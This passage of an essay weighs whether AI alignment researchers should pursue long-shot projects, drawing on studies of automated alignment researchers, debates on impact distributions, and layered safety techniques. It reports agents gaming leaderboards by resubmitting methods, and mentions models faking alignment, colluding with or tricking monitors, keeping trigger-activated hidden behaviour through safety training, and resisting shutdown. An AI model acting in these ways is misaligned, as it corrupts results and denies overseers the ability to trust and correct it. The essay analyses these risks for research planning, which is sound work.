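The results for deception suggest that the basic idea explains only part of a method's success. The best human idea and the best automated method both worked mainly by training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives when asked plainly. Yet Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the human researchers closed 20% of the gap and the automated ones closed 85%. The difference came from refinements, which only the agents could test.

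Most of the agents' progress looked like incremental research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following an approach from 2023. Scores kept rising while the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly. Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found no clear difference.

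They also required the agents to be original on two failures, accepting a method only if another model rated it novel enough. The resulting methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. These results are consistent with novelty making outcomes more variable, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

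#### What a score makes possible

Researchers have less need to predict which ideas will work when each attempt takes half an hour. Suppose each of 150 ideas has an independent 1% chance of success. Trying them all gives a 78% chance that at least one succeeds. A researcher who needs two years for each attempt can't do this and has to rely on the weak foresight described earlier. On problems where a score measures success well, quick attempts make long shots much easier to justify, provided that the ideas are different enough to fail for different reasons, but the agents' 150 attempts often weren't that different.

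Quick automated attempts also lower the counterfactual value of human work on the same problems. If a team of agents can find a comparable fix in a day, a person who spends a year looking for one has probably added little. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that agents also outperformed human researchers on another problem with a clear measure of success, training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

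This can be overstated. A blog version of Chen and colleagues' study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which omits the paper's restriction to failures that are already well characterised. People had to choose those failures and validate the benchmarks first. When the agents optimised only one benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't generalise. For now, designing a good set of tests may be the more valuable human contribution, and it is fairly low-risk work.

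Agents also sometimes cheat to raise their scores. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. One of these reached the top three on its leaderboard. The team was able to exclude the cheating attempts because it had written rules that a monitor could check.

#### Problems without a score

Many of alignment's hardest questions have no such score, and generating many ideas with little effort could make matters worse there. Suppose 1,000 proposals include ten that would work, and a reviewer approves nine of those ten but also 5% of the others. The reviewer approves about 59 proposals, of which about 50 are wrong. Generating 10,000 proposals would produce ten times as many good ones. But still only about 15% of the approved proposals would work, so better checking would help far more than additional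 ideas.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could fail in this way even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. Many alignment tasks are hard for people to supervise, so a research programme could produce a convincing case for a system's safety that contains errors neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a system they had failed to align. In an ordinary failed long shot, by contrast, everyone knows the project didn't work.

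A human researcher looking for a long shot has some reason to favour problems without a score, because AI agents are less likely to solve them first. But these problems also give researchers the least feedback, and funders are least able to recognise success on them. Developing a trustworthy score for one of them might be the best project of all, since it would make thousands of inexpensive attempts possible.

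### Whether impact can belong to one project

Weiler (2024) raises a more basic objection than the difficulty of measuring impact in *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. She doubts that impact can sensibly be assigned to one person, organisation or intervention at all.

Weiler's example is the polio vaccine. Its discovery saved nobody until governments and companies made and distributed the vaccine and people agreed to take it. The discoverers also depended on those who had taught and supported them. Weiler suspects that if we divided the credit among everyone who contributed, no individual would get orders of magnitude more than everybody else.

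Weiler also worries that the belief may lead people to look down on teachers, nurses and civil servants, or to set aside ordinary honesty when a big opportunity seems to require it. These concerns are serious and are reasons to be careful with the claim, but they don't bear on whether it is true. She accepts that harmful, useless and beneficial actions differ enormously. She first called the essay *There are no massive differences in impact between individuals*, changed the title the next day, and within two weeks had softened its main conclusion.

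Sharing credit doesn't necessarily remove the skew. Suppose one project is worth 1,000 units and another is worth 1, and each has ten equal contributors. Each contributor's share is 100 units in the first project and 0.1 in the second, so the ratio is still 1,000 to 1. The ratio shrinks only if larger successes have more contributors. They often do, as with the vaccine, so Weiler is probably right that a careful accounting would make impact less unequal. But a project worth 1,000 times as much would need 1,000 times as many contributors to close the gap completely.

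The best reply in the comments on the essay is that how much credit you deserve is a separate question from whether you should act. If many people have worked towards a goal and your action decides whether they succeed, you don't deserve all the praise, but the full difference between success and failure should count in your decision. If somebody else would have stepped in, only the difference between your doing it and their doing it should count. The long-shot argument depends on this counterfactual impact, which can be very large even when hundreds of people share the credit.

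Another commenter objected that people rarely know what everyone else would otherwise do, and that thinking in shares of credit can help them coordinate. Suppose five teams are all essential to an alignment method worth 100 units, and each could produce 30 units by working alone on something else. Each team sees that the method would fail without it, so it counts the full 100 and stays. Together they produce 100 units when they could have produced 150. If each team counted only a fifth of the credit, 20 units, it would see that it could do better with the 30 units from working alone. A large research programme that depends on many groups could keep them from more valuable work in the same way.

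In the same discussion, one commenter guessed that, among people trying to do good with their work, those at the 50th and 99.99th percentiles differ in eventual impact by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. Weiler replied that she didn't know where to start in estimating this. The commenter thought the gap between ex-post and ex-ante distributions was a stronger objection to the power-law claim, though not a decisive one. He also pointed out that comparing options carefully is worthwhile even without a power law, because if some are twice as good in expectation as others, that is already worth a lot of effort to find out.

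## How the conditions for success in alignment change the case for long shots

Whether to gamble on a breakthrough depends partly on whether one breakthrough would be enough. One can be enough in a strong-link problem, where the outcome depends on the best contributions, as when ten teams look for the same proof and only one needs to find it. In a weak-link problem, the outcome depends on the worst contributions, as when one bad weld sinks a submarine whose other welds are good.

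Advocates of riskier science often treat research as a strong-link problem, in which a few great results can justify many failures because good theories survive and people eventually drop the bad ones. But bad results can do lasting damage before people drop them. Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent research linking vaccination to autism turned many parents against vaccines, and some still refused them long after other researchers had refuted the claim.

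Both sides are partly right, because finding a method and relying on it are different stages. The search for alignment methods looks like a strong-link problem, since a hundred useless methods waste only effort if nobody uses them. Once developers rely on a method to control a dangerous system, one serious failure might be enough for a catastrophe. The earlier calculation about keeping the best of many results therefore applies only to the search.

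Even closely related safety measures can differ in this way. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky imagines ten companies with equally capable models. If three make their models impossible to steal, the world is hardly safer, because a thief can steal one of the other seven. But if an attacker has secretly sabotaged seven of the models, having three reliable ones is very valuable. Preventing theft is a weak-link problem here, while preventing sabotage is closer to a strong-link one.

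### One hard problem or many smaller ones

Some researchers think that success in alignment depends on a few very hard problems, and that progress elsewhere hardly counts. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argues that most people in AI safety work on easy problems rather than plausible bottlenecks to human survival. He attributes this largely to selection. In his example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. She correctly concludes that she is making no progress and moves to another area. Bob works on debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He soon has small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. If this happens across the field, most of the people who stay will be working on whatever produces visible results.

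Wentworth assumes that this has happened and links to other posts for the evidence. He also accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones, since the selection would look the same either way. He wants to recruit people who can see a way to make progress on the hard problems, which he thinks takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. He doesn't advise everyone to take long shots, and someone with no idea where to start should probably do what Alice did.

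Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* presents the field very differently, as many separate open problems, such as measuring how aligned a model is, checking whether a model's written reasoning reflects its actual reasoning, and detecting unusual activity inside a network. Anthropic says the list is incomplete and doesn't claim that every problem on it is essential. It also describes three reasons a developer might think a system is safe: the system lacks dangerous abilities, it is aligned well enough, or safeguards would stop it from causing a catastrophe even if it tried. Any one of these could be enough, so failing to solve one problem wouldn't necessarily mean failing overall.

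The two views differ partly over who has to solve the hardest problems. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky describes how fairly simple measures might keep roughly human-level AI systems under control while they do useful work. Even a few months of this could yield the equivalent of millions of years of human labour, much of it on alignment. Human researchers would then only need to make the first systems safe enough to use. Wentworth describes the hope that near-term AI systems will solve the harder problems as one of the rationalisations people give for avoiding them. If he is right, steady progress on today's systems may never solve those problems.

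### Layers that fail together

A developer who doesn't trust any single method can combine several, so that a catastrophe happens only if they all fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit depends on whether the methods fail independently. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time have a 1 in 10 billion chance of failing together if their failures are independent. If they always fail in the same conditions, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single method.

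A small overlap removes most of the benefit. Suppose there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten layers, which otherwise fail independently. The chance of total failure is then about 1%, roughly 100 million times higher than under full independence. Ten more layers with the same weakness would barely reduce it.

Dung and Mai looked for this kind of overlap among seven techniques. Three take few extra resources to add to current training methods: RLHF, a version of it that uses feedback from AI instead of people, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. The others are debate, representation engineering, iterated amplification and Scientist AI. Representation engineering finds and changes the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into pieces that AI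 systems can do, and a new system learns from the combined result. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

They then asked which of seven conditions might defeat each technique. The counts below follow their written discussion.

| Condition | Techniques it might defeat, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | 6 |
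| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 5 |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | 5 |
| AI systems collude with one another | 4 |
| Narrow training on something like insecure code makes a model misbehave widely | 4 |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | 4 |
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | 2 |

The three cheap techniques share almost all their weaknesses, so using them together may provide much less protection than it appears to. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better because, by these judgements, only dangerous generalisation threatens both. However, nobody has shown that the two can work together in a leading model.

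The analysis is a set of informed guesses, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. A condition that might defeat two methods won't necessarily defeat both at once, and the counts don't show how likely any condition is. But Dung and Mai cite some experimental support for the general worry, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which three standard kinds of safety training together failed to remove a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt could activate. Anthropic raises a related concern that an AI system used to monitor another might fail exactly when the other behaves maliciously, because the monitored system has tricked it or the two are colluding.

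When safety layers share weaknesses, that is a good reason to fund unusual approaches. Suppose a developer's existing safety layers all fail together 10% of the time. Adding another layer with the same weaknesses leaves the risk at 10%, however well it performs in ordinary conditions. An independent method that fails half the time would cut the risk to 5%. So an unreliable method can be worth more than a reliable one if it fails for different reasons.

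A different method does little to reduce the risk if it will probably never work. An independent long shot with a 5% chance of success cuts the 10% risk by only half a percentage point. The risk is also harder to reduce if developers won't adopt a method that works. Dung and Mai think companies are unlikely to accept the loss of performance that Scientist AI would probably involve, and suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed to pursue it.

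Dung and Mai disagree with Wentworth about debate. He uses it as his example of easy work that doesn't address a probable bottleneck, but in their analysis it is one of only two techniques that early deception wouldn't defeat. Researchers who disagree about the bottleneck will also disagree about which projects are long shots and which are distractions.

### Five parts or one long shot

Layers are alternatives, but some parts of a solution may all be necessary. Suppose success needs five parts, and the field has an independent 50% chance of solving each in time. The chance of solving all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. One group can raise the chance for each part by five percentage points. Another can pursue a long shot with a 5% chance of solving everything, whether or not the field solves the individual parts.

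Raising every part to 55% increases the chance of success by 1.9 percentage points. The long shot adds 4.8 points, because it can help in every case where the parts would have failed. If the parts start at 90%, raising them all to 95% adds 18 points, while the long shot adds only 2, because most of the time the field would have succeeded without it.

| Starting chance for each part | Overall chance | Added by raising one part 5 points | Added by raising all five 5 points | Added by the long shot |
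|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.2 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 59% | 3.3 | 18.3 | 2.0 |

The two strategies are about equal when each part has a 63% chance of success. But improving all five parts may take five teams, while the long shot may take only one. If one team can improve only one part, the long shot is better until each part's chance of success reaches about 86%. The choice therefore depends on how close the field is to success and how much work each option takes.

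The result also depends heavily on the assumed 5% chance that the long shot solves everything. If the chance is 1%, the long shot adds only about one percentage point when the parts start at 50%. That is still three times what one team adds by improving a single part, but half of what five teams add by improving them all.

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about the initial chance of success. According to 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky thinks things have a roughly even chance of going well even if humanity continues to handle AI recklessly. If the example also started with an even chance of success, each part would have a chance of about 87%, and one team would add slightly more by improving a part than by taking the long shot. Karnofsky's estimate covers much more than technical alignment, so it is only loosely comparable to the example. Pace, who thought a technical solution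 improbable, would have more reason to choose the long shot.

#### When one part is much harder

The parts probably aren't equally hard. If four of them each have a 95% chance of success and the fifth has 20%, the overall chance is 16%. Raising the fifth part to 25% adds 4.1 percentage points to the overall chance, while raising one of the others to certainty adds only 0.9. In that case, a researcher should work on the hard part even if progress there is much slower.

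This gives a limited version of Wentworth's argument. If a necessary part has almost no chance of being solved, improving the others achieves almost nothing. But work on the hard part doesn't have to be a gamble. A programme that reliably raises the chance of solving it from 20% to 25% would help slightly more than a project with a 5% chance of solving it completely, which would raise the overall chance to 24%.

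#### When the parts succeed or fail together

Shared causes raise the chance that all the necessary parts succeed, whereas they lower the chance that at least one layer holds. If all five parts succeed or fail together, the overall chance is 50% instead of 3%. Raising every part to 55% then adds five percentage points, while an independent long shot adds only 2.5.

A less extreme example is more plausible. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. Every part has a 90% chance of success in the easy case and a 10% chance in the hard case, so the average is still 50%. The overall chance of success is about 30%, nearly all of it from the easy case. Raising the chance of every part by five percentage points in both cases adds about nine points to the overall chance, while a long shot with a 5% chance in both cases adds 3.5 points.

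The original comparison, with each part at 50%, favoured the long shot by more than two to one. Here the average chance for each part is the same, but the steady work is more than twice as good as the long shot. This is because steady work is most valuable if alignment is fairly easy, and the calculation that treats the parts as independent leaves that possibility out. Someone who is unsure how hard alignment is should therefore be less drawn to long shots than someone who is confident that it is hard.

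### Whether someone else would have succeeded

All these figures assume that nobody else would have solved the problem. Ngo objects that success and counterfactual impact have very different distributions, because somebody else is usually close to achieving the same thing. He suggests that if Facebook hadn't become the leading social network, MySpace would have, and that Leibniz would have developed calculus without Newton. Small differences in quality can produce huge differences in earnings or fame, even if the runner-up would have done almost as much for the world.

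Ngo adds that entrepreneurs already have strong incentives to influence millions of people, so they have probably tried most of the obvious gambles. He admits that existential risk seems to be an exception, since a small group working on it has had a large influence, and he isn't sure how to reconcile this with the rest of his view. One explanation is that the group had few competitors. If so, the number of others trying would be a better guide to counterfactual impact than the size of the success.

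This correction can favour long shots. In the earlier example, the safe project had an 80% chance of producing 1 unit, and the long shot had a 1% chance of producing 50. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone else would complete the safe project anyway, but only a 20% chance that someone else would achieve the long shot. The safe project's expected value then falls from 0.8 to 0.08 units, while the long shot's falls from 0.5 to 0.4, which makes the long shot five times as valuable. Companies have commercial reasons to do some kinds of safety work, so a researcher who does that work may change very little.

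But safe projects could just as easily be the more neglected ones. Many groups might pursue a famous problem with a large reward while nobody volunteers for a dull evaluation that developers need. Automated research also makes people easier to replace on any problem with a clear score. A researcher should therefore ask who else would do each project, instead of assuming that risky ones are more neglected.

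### Results that do harm

The usual long shot produces either a large benefit or nothing. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argue in *Counterproductive Altruism* that the reasons people give for expecting a few enormously good projects also support expecting a few enormously bad ones. If both kinds exist, we can't judge a type of project by its best examples. The type could be harmful on balance even if nearly every project of that type did some good.

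A person who takes on a vital problem may cause such harm by leading someone more capable to decide that the problem no longer needs attention. In the rare cases where the more capable person would have succeeded and the first person fails, the loss is as large as the success would have been. Kokotajlo and Oprea say that this might be less likely than someone else succeeding anyway. But the possibility shows that we can't assume every failed project has zero impact.

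Karnofsky says in the 80,000 Hours interview that developers might adopt a promising alignment method that later fails, and so neglect another that would have worked. He also says that a method that works could make people think the whole problem is solved, or help a small group keep control of AI systems and seize power. Incremental projects can also have these effects, as the dispute over RLHF shows, but a result presented as a complete solution is more likely to persuade people to stop looking for alternatives.

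In the five-part example, suppose the long shot has a 5% chance of solving everything, a 5% chance of ruining whatever chance the field had, and otherwise changes nothing. If each part has a 50% chance of success, the long shot still raises the overall chance by 4.7 percentage points, because there was little to lose. If each part has a 90% chance, it lowers the overall chance by 0.9 points. It breaks even when the field's overall chance is already 50%. A field that will probably fail can therefore reasonably take gambles that would be reckless if it were likely to succeed.

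#### How confident anyone can be of helping

Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, asked Karnofsky whether people working on a well-defined AI project could be reasonably sure that it would help, suggesting odds of 60 to 40, or perhaps only 51 to 49. Karnofsky said he tends to think it is "worse than 51/49" and closer to "50+ε%", or barely better than even. People have since reported this as a 49% chance that he is making things worse, a figure he didn't give. His estimate covered all the effects of an action on the very long-run future, and he agreed that 60 to 40 is more reasonable for someone with a narrower aim.

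A small improvement in a project's odds of doing good rather than harm can greatly increase its expected benefit. If the good and bad outcomes are the same size, a 51% chance of the good one gives an expected benefit of 2% of that size, while a 60% chance gives 20%. The project with the worse odds would need outcomes ten times as large to be equally worthwhile. A researcher might therefore gain more by making a project less likely to do harm than by making it more ambitious.

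Wiblin pointed out that doubling all safety work seems much more likely to help than any single project. Karnofsky agreed, because good and bad results partly cancel when there are many of them. Suppose 10,000 independent projects each have a 51% chance of producing one unit of good and a 49% chance of producing one unit of harm. Their combined effect would have about a 98% chance of being positive.

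Heavy tails weaken this reassurance. If one of those projects has as large an effect as all the others combined, whether the total is good or bad depends almost entirely on that project, so the chance of a good outcome falls back to about 51%. An advocate who expects one project to matter more than the rest can't also rely on a large number of projects to average out the harm. That makes it more important to check a potentially huge result before anyone acts on it.

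### Results that arrive too late

An alignment method is useful only if it is ready before developers need it. Forecasts made in 2026 still disagree by decades about when AI will be powerful enough to make the hardest problems urgent. As an illustration, suppose there is an even chance that the deadline comes by 2030 on a fast view and by 2050 on a slow view. Suppose also that, on each view, the chance of it arriving in a given year stays the same until it arrives.

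| | Fast view | Slow view |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a two-year project finishes in time | 71% | 94% |
| Chance that a ten-year project finishes in time | 18% | 75% |
| Added by a ten-year long shot worth 4.8 points if it is in time | 0.9 points | 3.6 points |

The comparison with shorter projects is more useful for someone planning a career. A researcher could complete five two-year projects in the time one ten-year project takes. Without a deadline, the ten-year project would need five times the expected value of each short one to break even. With a deadline, it would need about 5.6 times on the slow view and 11 times on the fast view, because some of the short projects would finish in time even if the long one didn't.

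A long project can still be useful if it produces results along the way. A ten-year research agenda that yields a usable test after two years still has some value if the deadline comes in the third. This is another reason to divide ambitious agendas into smaller papers. Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods in reserve. For example, if AI systems begin to resist being shut down, it would help to have already developed a way of training systems that don't.

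The slow view strengthens the case for long shots less than the table suggests, because other researchers also have more time. If the field raised each of the five parts from 50% to 90% before the long shot finished, a success would add only 2 points instead of 4.8. The chance of missing the deadline reduces that to about 1.5 points on the slow view. This is still more than the 0.9 on the fast view, but the gap is much smaller.

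Replacement also matters less on the fast view, because being slightly ahead of everyone else is more valuable when time is short. Suppose a researcher could finish a method in three years, and someone else would otherwise finish it in five. The two-year difference matters only if the deadline falls between those dates, which has a 17% chance on the fast view and a 5% chance on the slow view.

AI systems could also overtake a slow project before it finishes. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin notes that AI might speed up cancer research by a factor of 10 or 100, perhaps from 2030, and that people who had spent years on it might then feel they had wasted some of their time. The same could happen to alignment researchers if Karnofsky's hopes for automated research are right. A theory that would take people until 2036 might then take a few months, and the more useful human work would be making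 those AI systems safe to use and their results possible to check. If people can't trust the systems to do conceptual research, a long human project keeps more of its value, but only if it finishes before the deadline.
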